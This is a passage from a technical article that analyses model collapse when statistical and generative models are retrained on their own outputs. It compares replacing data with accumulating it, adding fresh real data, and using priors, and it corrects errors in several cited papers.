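A second parameter can describe an interaction that makes pairs of spins more or less likely to agree. Here every pair interacts equally, so the total agreement depends only on the square of the sum. The model now preserves the averages of both the sum and its square. Collapse requires every configuration to have the same sum, which can be any of −N, −N + 2, and so on up to N. The interaction therefore raises the number of absorbing states from two to N + 1. In the states between the extremes, both parameters go to infinity while their ratio stays finite.

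These end states differ in how much variety they keep. With 20 spins and a final sum of zero, the model produces all 184,756 configurations with ten spins up and ten down, each equally often, and its entropy is 87 percent of that of 20 fair coins. Without the interaction, a model with the same number of spins ends in a single configuration. A fully absorbed model can therefore keep most of its variety if its parameters fix only a minor feature of the data.

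The martingale property also limits how far the final sum can move. Averaged over many runs, the sum and its square must both equal their starting values. For 20 independent fair spins, the average square is 20, so the final sum is typically within about 4.5 of zero. This explains why the final sums in 100 simulations with an interaction stayed fairly close to the initial sums.

At the other extreme, a model can have a separate parameter for each of the 2^N configurations. It then behaves like the earlier vocabulary model, and only one configuration survives.

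The proof requires bounded statistics, which a normal distribution doesn't have. This is why its fitted mean can keep changing when the variance is known. The claim that maximum likelihood always leads to absorbing states therefore does not hold for all exponential families.

### Retraining as a random walk

The absorbing states are where the parameters can end up, but finding how fast they get there and how other data affect them requires an equation for the parameters themselves. Suppose each round uses M generated points, m outside points from a fixed distribution q, and possibly a prior. Outside data are any data that do not depend on the current model, and they count as fresh real data if q is the true distribution. A prior p₀(η) gives some parameter values more weight before any data are seen. With a prior, the modeller picks the parameter that maximises the probability of the data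 times p₀(η), which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

For large M, each round changes the parameters only slightly, so time can be treated as continuous. Let τ = t/M, so that one unit of τ is M rounds. The natural parameters then follow

dη = −J⁻¹ ∇U dτ + dW,

U(η) = ½ ln det J − u ln p₀(η) + m KL(q‖η).

The term dW is random noise with covariance J⁻¹ dτ. It represents the sampling error of maximum likelihood, added up over the rounds. The switch u is 1 if the modeller uses the prior and 0 otherwise. KL(q‖η) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted model from the outside source, and ∇U is the gradient of U. The parameters drift towards lower values of U at a rate that depends on the Fisher information.

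One term in U moves the model towards the values the prior favours, and another moves it towards the outside data. The third, ½ ln det J, corrects for a small bias in maximum-likelihood estimates of natural parameters. With no prior and no outside data, changing variables from η to the averages of T(y) removes the drift completely. Those averages then move only through noise with covariance J dτ, which vanishes where the model's outputs no longer vary.

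The 2025 preprint of *Lost in Retraining* contains two slips in applying these equations. Let μ be the average spin in the Ising model without interaction. The preprint gives its motion as dμ = √(1 − μ²) dW. But each round averages NM spins, so the variance of the change is (1 − μ²)/(NM) per round, or (1 − μ²)/N per unit of τ. The equation should read

dμ = √((1 − μ²)/N) dW.

With 20 spins and 50 configurations per round, the expected value of 1 − μ² would halve in about 35 rounds under the preprint's equation and in 693 under the corrected one. The preprint's simulations support the correction, because the time to collapse grew in proportion to NM, the number of spins times the number of configurations per round.

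The preprint's other slip is to overstate the loss of entropy by a factor of two. A model with D parameters loses D/2 units of expected entropy per unit of τ, or D/(2M) per round, but the preprint gives D per unit of τ. The factor of ½ comes from Itô's rule, the chain rule for random processes, which says that noise changes the average of a curved function by half the curvature times the variance. The curvature of the entropy with respect to the averages of T(y) is −J⁻¹, and their variance is J per unit of τ, so each parameter contributes −½.

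A calculation for the fair coin confirms the factor of one half. The coin's entropy starts at ln 2, or 0.693, and with 100 tosses per round it falls by 0.005 per round at the corrected rate. It therefore runs out after 139 rounds, which is exactly the average time to absorption given by the standard formula from genetics. The uncorrected rate would give 69 rounds. The corrected rate also reproduces the earlier figures for how fast a normal distribution's standard deviation shrinks in a typical run under maximum likelihood.

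The entropy of a discrete distribution is never negative, so it can fall at this constant rate only until the model reaches an absorbing state. The formula also assumes that h(y) is constant. Despite these two minor errors, the main qualitative conclusion still holds that models with more parameters lose information faster. This agrees with the doubled loss that *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds for a normal distribution with unknown variance.

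### One outside point in every round

With outside data or a prior, the equation can have a stationary distribution, which is

p(η) ∝ p₀(η)^(2u) exp(−2m KL(q‖η)).

If the right-hand side has a finite total, the parameters keep fluctuating with this spread and never get stuck. If the total is infinite, no stationary distribution exists and the model collapses. M does not appear in the formula, so the m outside points matter even if M is a million times larger. In ordinary statistics, one point among a million would have almost no effect.

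Without a prior, the formula is simple to interpret because exp(−2m KL(q‖η)) is, up to a constant factor, the likelihood of 2m observations whose averages match those of q. With one outside point per round, the parameter is therefore about as uncertain as an estimate from two observations.

An exact calculation for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 confirms this. Let V be the variance of the current estimate around the truth. The next estimate averages M generated points and m fresh real ones. The generated points carry the old error plus a new sampling error, so the next variance is

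[M²(V + 1/M) + m] / (M + m)².

Setting this equal to V gives the stationary variance

V = (M + m) / (m(2M + m)),

which approaches 1/(2m) as M grows. The table shows the variance at each round when round 1 uses 100 real points and later rounds use M = 100 generated points.

| Fresh real points per round | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 10.0 | Unbounded |
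| 1 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

One fresh point per round stops the error from growing without bound. But the error still becomes 50 times larger than after the first fit, because the original 100 real points gradually lose their influence. Although the chain takes in plenty of real data over the long run, nearly all of the final variance comes from sampling error in the generated data, which contributes 0.498, compared with 0.005 from the randomness of the real points.

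The table also shows why a single point can matter when M is huge. The fresh points take about M/m rounds to have an effect. With a million generated points per round, one real point per round would make little difference until about a million rounds had passed, and over a few dozen rounds there would be little error to correct. The result takes the number of rounds to infinity first, then the batch size. If M goes to infinity with the number of rounds fixed, one outside point has no effect, as classical statistics predicts.

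For the coin, the stationary distribution of the estimate is a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters 2mθ₀ and 2m(1 − θ₀), where θ₀ is the true probability of heads and m is the number of real tosses added per round. Sewall Wright found the same distribution for the frequency of a gene in a small population that receives immigrants. With a fair coin and one real toss per round, both parameters are 1, so the distribution is uniform. After enough rounds, the estimate is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.45 and 0.55. If the true probability is 0.2, still with one real toss per round, the estimate is below 0.01 about a fifth of the time. The real tosses keep the estimate from getting stuck at 0 or 1, but the fitted model at any given round provides almost no information about the real coin.

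Rare items fare even worse. Suppose a model stores word frequencies, generates a million words per round and receives one real word per round. Suppose also that the real vocabulary is so large that the outside words practically never repeat. A formula that Warren Ewens derived in 1972 for genetic variants gives the expected number of distinct words in the long run:

2(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M + 1)).

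For M = 1,000,000 this is about 27. About seven of those words would each have a share above 1 percent, and those seven would together make up 98 percent of the text. New words keep arriving, so the vocabulary never shrinks permanently to a single word, but few people would say the model has avoided collapse.

In the preprint, the effect of one outside data point depends on the model, the prior and the outside distribution q. The result also needs a new outside point in every round, since a point added only once would soon lose its influence. King's College London's publicity for the paper, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), goes further and reports that one data point from the outside world is enough to prevent collapse "in all cases".

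Adding one outside data point per round can still fail if it is the same point each time. In one of the preprint's simulations, each round's training data combined 50 generated configurations of ten spins with one fixed configuration whose spins summed to −6. The model did not collapse, but it settled around the fixed configuration, which need not be related to the truth. If all ten spins in that configuration had pointed up, the model would have ended with all spins up. In general, to avoid collapse, the averages of the sufficient statistics under q must lie strictly inside the range of possible averages.

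That condition is stricter for models with more parameters. In the Ising model with an interaction, if the same configuration is added repeatedly and its spins sum to zero, there is still an absorbing state in which every configuration's spins sum to zero. The preprint's simulation of that case avoided collapse, but it also used a prior. Drawing new outside points from a varied source each time avoids this problem.

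### When a prior helps and when it doesn't

Many practical training methods include regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. A penalty on squared parameters is equivalent to MAP estimation with a normal prior centred on zero. *Lost in Retraining* tested such a prior, with variance 2 for each parameter, in the Ising model with an interaction. The parameters did not diverge over ten million rounds, and their distribution matched the square of the prior, a normal distribution with variance 1.

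The square of the prior does not depend on the original data. Suppose the original data come from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, and the modeller's prior for the mean is normal with centre 0 and variance 1. With 100 generated points per round, the prior acts like one extra data point at 0 in every round, so the average estimate moves halfway to 0 every 70 rounds. Eventually the estimate fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the true mean of 5 can't be recovered from the model's output.

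With recursive retraining, maximum likelihood amplifies chance patterns in the first dataset, while MAP estimation replaces the dataset's influence with the modeller's assumptions. MAP estimation can be preferable if the prior is good, but the benefit then comes from what the modeller already knew, not from the retraining.

Some priors don't even prevent absorption. For a Poisson model with mean ϑ, *Lost in Retraining* considers an exponential prior proportional to exp(−λϑ), with λ positive. If S is the sum of the M generated counts, the next estimate is

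S / (M + λ).

Once every count in a batch is zero, the estimate stays at zero forever. The prior makes this happen sooner because it favours small values and shrinks the expected mean by a factor of M/(M + λ) each round. In the stationary formula, the weighting stays positive as η = ln ϑ goes to −∞, so its integral is infinite.

The failure depends on whether the modeller applies MAP estimation to ϑ or to its logarithm. Switching to the logarithm stretches the scale near zero, which changes the value with the highest probability density. If the modeller converts the same exponential prior into a density for ln ϑ and maximises the posterior on that scale, the estimate becomes (S + 1)/(M + λ). This is positive even if all the counts are zero, so the model no longer collapses. Two modellers with identical beliefs about ϑ can therefore reach opposite outcomes, so advice to use a prior is incomplete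 unless it specifies the scale.

Outside data keep the Poisson estimate from converging to zero under either convention. With the prior on ϑ and m outside counts per round drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean ϑ₀, the estimate has a stationary Gamma distribution with mean mϑ₀/(m + λ). Simulations with one outside count and 200 generated ones agreed closely with the formula. For small ϑ₀, however, the estimate is often near zero. With a true mean of 0.1, no prior and one outside count per round, it is below 0.001 about 31 percent of the time.

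### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Cognitive scientists had reached a similar conclusion about priors nearly two decades earlier. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous learner's utterances. Each learner combines a shared prior with what they hear to get a posterior, a probability for each possible language. The prior represents anything that makes some languages easier to learn, including memory limits, and need not be innate knowledge of grammar.

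If each learner picks a language at random according to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior. Suppose the previous learner's language h already has the prior distribution P(h). The utterances d then have the overall distribution P(d) that the prior predicts, and the next learner's language has the distribution

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h),

where the sum runs over all possible utterances. Another generation leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior is a stationary distribution. The chain converges to it from any start as long as learners can eventually move between all the languages and the chain does not simply cycle. Hearing more utterances slows the convergence but does not change the limit.

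MAP learners in *Lost in Retraining* instead converge to the square of the prior, which is more concentrated on the values the prior favours. The two results differ because sampling from the posterior adds noise. In the normal example, MAP estimation gives a stationary variance close to 1/2 when the prior variance is 1. A sampling learner adds posterior uncertainty with variance 1/(M + 1) in each round. This roughly doubles the noise without changing the pull of the prior, so the stationary variance becomes exactly 1 for every M.

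The squared prior is an approximation for large samples and continuous parameters, and it can be far off when learners choose among a few distinct options. Griffiths and Kalish use an example with two languages that agree about some objects and differ about others. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, the first language has a prior probability of 0.6, each learner hears one utterance, and 5 percent of utterances are mistakes.

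Learners who sample end up speaking the second language 40 percent of the time, matching the prior. In this example, their distance from that figure shrinks by about 60 percent per generation. Learners who always choose the more probable language end up speaking the second one only 4.5 percent of the time, well below the 31 percent that squaring the prior would give. Whenever an utterance fits both languages equally well, they all choose the first, so each learner's slight preference for it leads the chain to use it almost all the time.

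That 4.5 percent would be the same for any prior probability between 0.5 and 0.95, because in that range the prior only breaks ties. Above 0.95, the learners would choose the first language whatever they heard, and the second would disappear after one generation. Griffiths and Kalish find that the outcome for learners who maximise depends on both the prior and how much information passes between generations. In a retrained model, a preference too weak to notice in a single fit can therefore dominate the final result.

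### Beyond exponential families

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) does not assume a particular family of distributions, and the data may be numbers, texts or whole random curves. Each round draws N data points, each from an outside source with probability a and otherwise from the current model. The analysis assumes that the fitted model reproduces its training data exactly, so the data can represent the model.

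If a is zero, the model converges with probability 1 to a single random data point and then repeats it forever. The proof extends the martingale argument from a few averages to a whole collection of averages that together determine the distribution. If a is positive, however small, the expected distribution μ̄ follows

μ̄ₜ₊₁ = a μ₀ + (1 − a) μ̄ₜ,

where μ₀ is the distribution of the outside source. The influence of the starting model fades by a factor of 1 − a each round, and the expected distribution converges to μ₀. Individual models keep fluctuating around it. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse, since the data are right on average but noisier than independent draws from the source.

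Borkar leaves open whether the long-run behaviour could depend on the starting model. In this setup it cannot, because each round has a probability of a^N that all N points come from the outside source. Such a round will eventually occur, and the model fitted to its data does not depend on any earlier model. With a = 0.01 and N = 100, however, the expected wait is 10^200 rounds.

Variety collapses completely at a = 0, while the Ising model keeps 184,756 configurations, because the two models are fitted differently. Borkar assumes an exact fit, and a model that reproduces its data exactly cannot generate a configuration missing from them. The Ising model has two parameters and produces every configuration with the right sum, including those absent from its training data. How much variety survives therefore depends on how the model generalises, which Borkar's assumption leaves out.

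According to King's College London, the published version of *Lost in Retraining* includes evidence of a similar phenomenon in restricted Boltzmann machines. These are small neural networks with a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units that capture patterns among the visible units. Because of the hidden units, the distribution of the visible data is generally not an exponential family, so the evidence suggests that the theory applies beyond the models in its proofs.

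The network's activation function, which converts a hidden unit's input into its output, may still affect where retraining ends up. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) examines how this function affects which distributions such networks tend to represent, and leaves its effect on collapse under retraining as a question for future work. In terms of the Ising example, the choice of function could change which features of the data a refit preserves, and so how much variety is left when the parameters stop moving.

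## What changes when old data are kept?

The coin example showed that an estimate settles at a random value near the truth when all earlier data stay in the pool. For the mean of a normal distribution, a short calculation gives the exact size of the remaining error.

### The error of a mean

Take the normal distribution with known variance 1 again, and let every round add n points to the pool. After t rounds, the estimate θ̂ₜ is the average of t batches. The next batch comes from a model with mean θ̂ₜ, so its own average is θ̂ₜ + eₜ₊₁, where the sampling error eₜ₊₁ has variance 1/n. The new estimate is

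[tθ̂ₜ + (θ̂ₜ + eₜ₊₁)] / (t + 1) = θ̂ₜ + eₜ₊₁/(t + 1).

Round g moves the estimate by an error of the usual size divided by g. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the mean squared error after T rounds is

(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/T²).

The sum in brackets does not exceed π²/6, or about 1.645, however large T becomes. Under replacement, the error is T/n. With n = 100, the error after 1,000 rounds is 10 under replacement and 0.016 under accumulation.

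Generated data never pull the estimate towards the truth, because each batch scatters around the current estimate. The error of the real sample, e₁, therefore remains in the estimate permanently at full size, even when real data make up only a thousandth of the pool. This error accounts for 61 percent of the final variance. Most of the rest is added in the early rounds, and the mean squared error reaches 94 percent of its limit after ten rounds.

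An analyst who mistook the whole pool for real data would be far too confident in the estimate. With n = 100, the pool has 10,000 points after 100 rounds, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.01, but the actual standard error is 0.13. By then the estimate moves by only about 0.001 per round, which is easy to mistake for convergence to the true value.

Accumulation is also worse than ignoring the generated data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) derive the factor of π²/6 for the mean of almost any distribution, and point out that the first real batch alone has a lower error. Their setting also allows new real data in every round, but when no new real data are added, a modeller who can identify the real batch gains nothing by including the generated data. The argument for accumulation is that nobody can reliably separate real from generated text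 on the web.

If the modeller can identify the original data, discarding old generated data does no harm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on a workflow in which each model learns from the original real data plus the latest generated batch. When the model estimates a mean and the batches are equal in size, including the real data halves the estimate's accumulated deviation from the real sample's average in every round, and the error approaches 4/(3n). This is less than the 1.645/n under accumulation, where the noise of every old batch stays in the pool. But the estimate never stops fluctuating around the average of the real sample.

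### How the batch size changes the constant

The factor of 1.645 assumes that all batches are the same size. If the real sample has n points and every generated batch has cn, the g-th generated batch makes up c/(1 + gc) of the pool when it arrives. Its average has an error with variance 1/(cn), so it adds

[c/(1 + gc)]² × 1/(cn) = (1/n) × c/(1 + gc)²

to the mean squared error. The final error is 1/n times

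1 + c[1/(1 + c)² + 1/(1 + 2c)² + 1/(1 + 3c)² + ...].

| Size of each generated batch, relative to the real sample | Final error, relative to round 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.995 |
| 1/10 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.645 |
| 10 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

A very large batch reproduces the current model almost exactly, so the pool mostly repeats the first estimate. With tiny batches, a few unusual points shift the model before it generates the next few, so chance deviations reinforce each other. As c goes to zero, the sum of the terms after the 1 approaches the area under 1/(1 + x)², which is 1, so the factor approaches 2. These two limits explain why Turgeman and Tirer's bounds for the fitted mean are one and two times its round-1 error.

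The table also shows that the share of real data in the pool is a poor measure of the damage. When each generated batch is 100 times the size of the real sample, real data make up less than 1 percent of the pool after the first batch, yet the error never rises by more than 2 percent.

### The Pólya urn

Adding simulated coin tosses to the data one at a time gives a process that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s. Two heads in ten real tosses correspond to an urn with two balls marked "heads" and eight marked "tails". At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same kind. The draw is a toss from the current model, and the extra ball adds that toss to the data.

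The order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Heads followed by tails has probability 2/10 × 8/11, and tails followed by heads has the same probability, 8/10 × 2/11. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that such a sequence behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random before the first toss. The share of heads converges to this hidden bias, which here has a Beta(2, 8) distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.12.

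About 95 percent of runs end with a share of heads between 0.03 and 0.48, and 2 percent end with a coin that favours heads. None end at exactly 0 or 1, whereas every run ends at one of those values when new data replace the old. But keeping the old data preserves only outcomes that appear in the real sample. If the true probability of heads is 0.2, ten real tosses contain no heads 11 percent of the time, and the urn can then never produce any.

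The same holds for words. If a word appears k times in a real corpus of n words and the model adds one word at a time, the word's final share follows a Beta(k, n − k) distribution. A word that appears once has about a 10 percent chance of ending with less than a tenth of its original share and a 5 percent chance of ending with more than three times its original share. But it always stays in the pool, whereas if new data replaced the old each round, it would have an 84 percent chance of vanishing within ten rounds.

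### Using the random limit to measure uncertainty

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) run this process on purpose in *Martingale posterior distributions*. They treat a parameter as uncertain only because most of the population is missing from the data. They simulate the missing observations one at a time from the model's predictions, updating the predictions after each one, until the estimate stops changing. Many runs from the same real data give different limits, and the distribution of these limits, called the martingale posterior, expresses the uncertainty about the parameter.

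A 1949 theorem of Joseph Doob implies that, with ordinary Bayesian predictions, the limits follow the usual posterior exactly. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. With a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior has mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.30. Each simulated path of 1,000 further observations settles at a different value, and the spread of these values closely matches the posterior.

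According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), the martingale posterior equals the standard Bayesian posterior whenever the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. The urn meets this condition, and Beta(2, 8) is the Bayesian posterior after two heads and eight tails under a limiting prior that adds no imaginary tosses.

This also explains the factor of 2 for tiny batches. Half of the final variance comes from the real sample, and half is the posterior uncertainty given that sample. A statistician can run a thousand chains to measure how uncertain the estimate is, but a developer who runs one chain gets a single random draw from the posterior, which is a worse estimate than the average of the real data. With larger batches, the limits would be too close together for the statistician to measure the uncertainty correctly. For batches of size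 n, their variance around the first estimate is 0.645/n instead of 1/n.

The random limit doesn't depend on having an exponential family. Fong and Yiu (2024), in *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*, study the update

θ_N = θ_{N−1} + (1/N) I(θ_{N−1})⁻¹ s(θ_{N−1}, Y_N).

Here Y_N is a point drawn from the current model, I is the Fisher information, and s is the slope of the log probability of Y_N with respect to the parameter. For a normal mean, the update is exactly the running average. Because Y_N is drawn from the current model, s averages zero, so the estimate is a martingale. It converges to a random limit if the fourth moment of the steps, before division by N, doesn't grow too fast with the parameter. Fong and Yiu verify this for a normal distribution with unknown variance and for the location of a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, which is not an exponential family.

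### Do old data help, or just more data?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proves the π²/6 bound for linear regression. Each example has d inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ². Every round reuses the same n sets of inputs, generates new outputs from the latest fitted weights, and fits the next weights to all the pairs so far. The errors in the weights again enter with factors 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For independent normal inputs with variance 1, the expected squared error on new real data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

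σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/T²).

With ten inputs, 100 examples per round and σ² = 1, this error starts at 0.11 and never exceeds 0.19. If each round's data replace the old data instead, the error reaches 11 after 100 rounds.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because accumulation trains later models on more data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* therefore also considers a regime in which round g uses gn examples, as in accumulation, but the latest model generates all the outputs. The error then grows like the logarithm of T, as it does when estimating a mean under replacement with linearly growing batches. After 100 rounds it is 0.58, much lower than under ordinary replacement but three times as high as under accumulation.

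The difference comes from how much of each batch's noise reaches the estimate. When the training set is a new batch of gn examples with no older data, the batch has noise variance proportional to 1/(gn), and all of that noise passes into the next model. Accumulation adds only n examples, so each batch is noisier, but the old data shrink its effect on the estimate by a factor of g, leaving a variance proportional to 1/(g²n). Accumulation also needs far fewer generated examples, with 9,900 over 100 rounds when n = 100, compared with 504,900 in the other regime.

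### Why so many models share the constant

Dey and Donoho prove that the variance also grows by the factor 1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/T² in many models beyond means and linear regression. The result holds for fixed T as n goes to infinity, and it covers exponential-family models with most standard estimators, including logistic regression and the sample median. After any number of rounds, the accumulated pool gives estimates as precise as those from a real sample at least 61 percent (6/π²) the size of the original. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution grows by the same factor.

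Close to the true parameters, fitting a logistic regression is almost the same problem as estimating the mean of a normal distribution, so the same calculation applies. This follows from a property called local asymptotic normality. With n data points, a good estimate usually lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the truth. Over this range, the log-likelihood of almost any smooth model is close to a parabola. The Fisher information determines its curvature, and the position of its peak varies approximately normally from sample to sample. For the mean of a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is exactly a parabola.

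Retraining could invalidate this argument by moving later models out of that range. Dey and Donoho rule this out for a fixed number of rounds using contiguity, a concept from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Contiguity means that if an event's probability goes to zero when all the data are real, it also goes to zero for the actual pool. They can then calculate the limiting distribution as if all the data were real and correct it afterwards. The correction shifts the centre of each batch by the error of the previous estimate, as in the calculation for the mean.

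The approximation breaks down if T grows too large for the sample size. For regression under replacement, Dey and Donoho approximate the fitted noise variance by

1 / (1/σ² + W√T/√n),

where W is a normal random variable with mean zero, and conclude that it goes to zero as the rounds go on. The conclusion is right, but the formula can't establish it. Once T is much larger than n, the formula gives a negative variance about half the time.

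They also tested logistic regression on four small real datasets, including medical records and the Titanic passenger list. Over 50 rounds, the test loss rose far less under accumulation than under replacement.

### Spread, bias and blur

Under replacement, a normal distribution with estimated variance almost certainly ends up with hardly any spread. Kazdan and colleagues calculate what happens under accumulation. At round g, maximum likelihood multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(ng²), whereas under replacement the factor is 1 − 1/n every time. As the rounds go to infinity, the expected variance approaches

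σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

and the mean squared error of the fitted mean approaches σ² minus this amount. With n = 100, the model keeps 98.4 percent of its variance on average. Even with n = 10 it keeps 84 percent. The variety of the coin follows the same formula, which gives the limiting standard deviation of 0.198 for ten tosses per round.

The main text of *Collapse or Thrive?* divides by the number of points minus one to get the fitted variance, but the proof divides by the number of points. With the main text's divisor, the loss of variance for n = 100 would be about 0.6 percent instead of 1.6 percent. Some loss would remain because the points in an accumulated pool are not independent, so the usual correction no longer removes all the bias.

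Accumulation is less effective against errors that are always in the same direction. A random error of size e at round g adds e²/g² to the mean squared error, and these contributions have a finite sum. A bias b shifts the estimate by b/g at round g, and the total shift grows without limit because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges. In Xu and colleagues' example of a biased mean, the bias alone produced a squared error of 50 per coordinate after 100 rounds of replacement. Under accumulation, the same bias would produce a squared error of only 0.13, though this would keep growing slowly.

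Kazdan and colleagues find such a case in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. Drawing from the model means picking a data point and adding random noise with standard deviation h, the width of the bump, so every round blurs the distribution further. After T rounds, the added variance is Th² under replacement and (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T)h² under accumulation. With h = 0.1, the added variance after 1,000 rounds is 10 under replacement and 0.07 under accumulation.

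Even when old data are kept, the blur grows without bound if the bandwidth h stays fixed. If h shrinks in proportion to the pool size raised to the power −1/5, a common choice in practice, the added variance has a finite limit. Some blurring can help when the initial bumps are too narrow, because the noise fills gaps between the data points. In several of Kazdan and colleagues' simulations, the fit to new real data improved as generated data accumulated.

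### Keeping everything but training on a sample

In Kazdan and colleagues' workflow, each model is trained on a random subset of the pool, and the size of the subset stays constant. They tested this in five settings, from normal distributions to language models. The test loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Dey and Donoho simulated the same workflow for the median of a normal distribution and could not tell after 100 rounds whether the error converges or keeps growing slowly.

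A short calculation for the mean settles this. Let Mₜ be the average of the pool after t rounds. The model learns from n of its nt points, so its estimate is Mₜ + sₜ, where the subsampling error sₜ has a variance of about (1/n)(1 − 1/t) for large n. The next batch inherits this error and adds its own, and the pool average moves by

(sₜ + eₜ₊₁)/(t + 1).

Adding up the variances, including the latest subsampling error, gives a mean squared error of

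(1/n)[3(1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/T²) − 2].

The error therefore converges to about 2.93 times its first-round value. Its increase over round 1 is exactly three times the increase under full accumulation. The same multiple applies to the median in the large-sample limit that Dey and Donoho simulate.

The fitted parameter itself, however, never converges. The pool average converges to a random value, but each model is fitted to a different subset of the pool, so its parameter fluctuates around that average with a variance of about 1/n. Averaging the parameters of many successive models would remove these fluctuations and recover the limit of the pool average, but not the true parameter value.

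The table compares the workflows for a mean with known variance, with the error of the first fit set to 1.

| Data used in each fit | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only, constant size | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Unbounded |
| Latest batch only, g times as large at round g | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | Unbounded |
| Random subset of the accumulated pool | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
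| Whole accumulated pool | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Original real data plus the latest batch | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Original real data only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How many rounds the guarantee covers

Barzilai and Shamir's bound for finite samples requires the following conditions on the model near the true parameter:

- The true parameter lies inside the allowed range, not on its edge, and different parameters give different distributions.
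- The set of possible outcomes is the same for all parameters.
- The log-likelihood is smooth, with bounded second and third derivatives, and its slope rarely takes extreme values.
- The Fisher information stays above some positive level in every direction.

For a model with d parameters and any small failure probability δ, suppose that

n ≥ c(log T + 1)² log²(7dT/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate after T generated batches lies within

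C√(log(4d/δ)/n)

of the truth. The constants c and C depend on the model but not on n or T. One version of the paper states this for exact maximum likelihood and another for points where the likelihood is flat, which is closer to what training algorithms actually find.

The proof uses the same cancellation as the calculation for the mean. The current estimate already maximises the likelihood of the old data, so only the new batch can move it, and the old data shrink that movement by roughly a factor of t. The variance of the summed random errors is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which stays bounded however many rounds are run. A second term arises because the curvature of the likelihood changes slightly as the estimate moves. The proof can't use cancellation for this term, and its bound grows with log T, so n must grow too.

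The required n grows roughly as the fourth power of log T and depends heavily on the unknown constant c. For one parameter and 95 percent confidence, a million points per round would be enough for about three trillion rounds if c were 1, but only about 20 rounds if c were 1,000. The theorem shows that very long chains can stay accurate, but without an estimate of c it can't guarantee that any particular chain will.

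The conditions also exclude some ordinary models. A normal distribution with unknown variance fails the slope condition because the slope involves the square of the data, which takes extreme values too often. Kazdan and colleagues' exact formula shows that this model is still stable under accumulation, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### When keeping the real data is not enough

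Barzilai and Shamir also construct models that collapse quickly under accumulation, even though maximum likelihood would recover the real distribution from enough real data. In the simplest example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α between 0 and 1/4, and at α = 0 it matches the real distribution exactly. For positive α, it places probability α/2 between 2 and 3. Half of that is spread evenly, and the other half is in a spike at an adjustable position. The spike becomes extremely narrow as α grows.

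Between 0 and 1, the model puts slightly more of its probability below 1 − 2α. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the largest α that leaves all the real points below 1 − 2α. This α is typically around 1/(2n). The first fit is excellent, but there is about a 20 percent chance that at least one of the next n generated points falls between 2 and 3, where real data never occur.

If that happens, the second fit can place its spike on the stray point. A narrow enough spike gives that point such a high likelihood that it outweighs a worse fit to all the others, including the real data. The estimate of α jumps, and the distance between the fitted and true distributions no longer shrinks as n grows, even though half of the pool is still real data.

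The width of the spike in this example has to depend on n. A more elaborate construction uses a single family of distributions for all sample sizes. The number of rounds before collapse then grows with n, but it can grow as slowly as desired, for instance in proportion to log log n, which is only 2.6 for a million points.

Both examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think such rapid collapse is unlikely unless tiny changes in the parameters can change the distribution drastically. But a related problem occurs in ordinary mixtures of normal distributions. Their likelihood grows without bound as one component narrows onto a single data point, so fitting software often enforces a minimum variance. Keeping the real data limits the damage from averaging noisy batches, but it can't protect a fitting method that lets one generated point outweigh all the rest.

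## How much fresh real data brings the estimates back to the truth?

Keeping old data stops the error from growing, but the estimate still settles at a random value because no later batch contains new information about the truth. Fresh real data supply that information. How fast they correct the estimate depends on whether old data stay in the pool and whether the modeller can tell real data from generated data.

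### The golden-ratio weight

Suppose first that the modeller discards all data from earlier rounds but can tell real observations from generated ones. The real data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. Each round combines n fresh real observations with n generated ones, and the new estimate of the mean is w times the real average plus (1 − w) times the generated average. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) study this workflow in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, partly because privacy laws can stop companies from keeping personal data for long.

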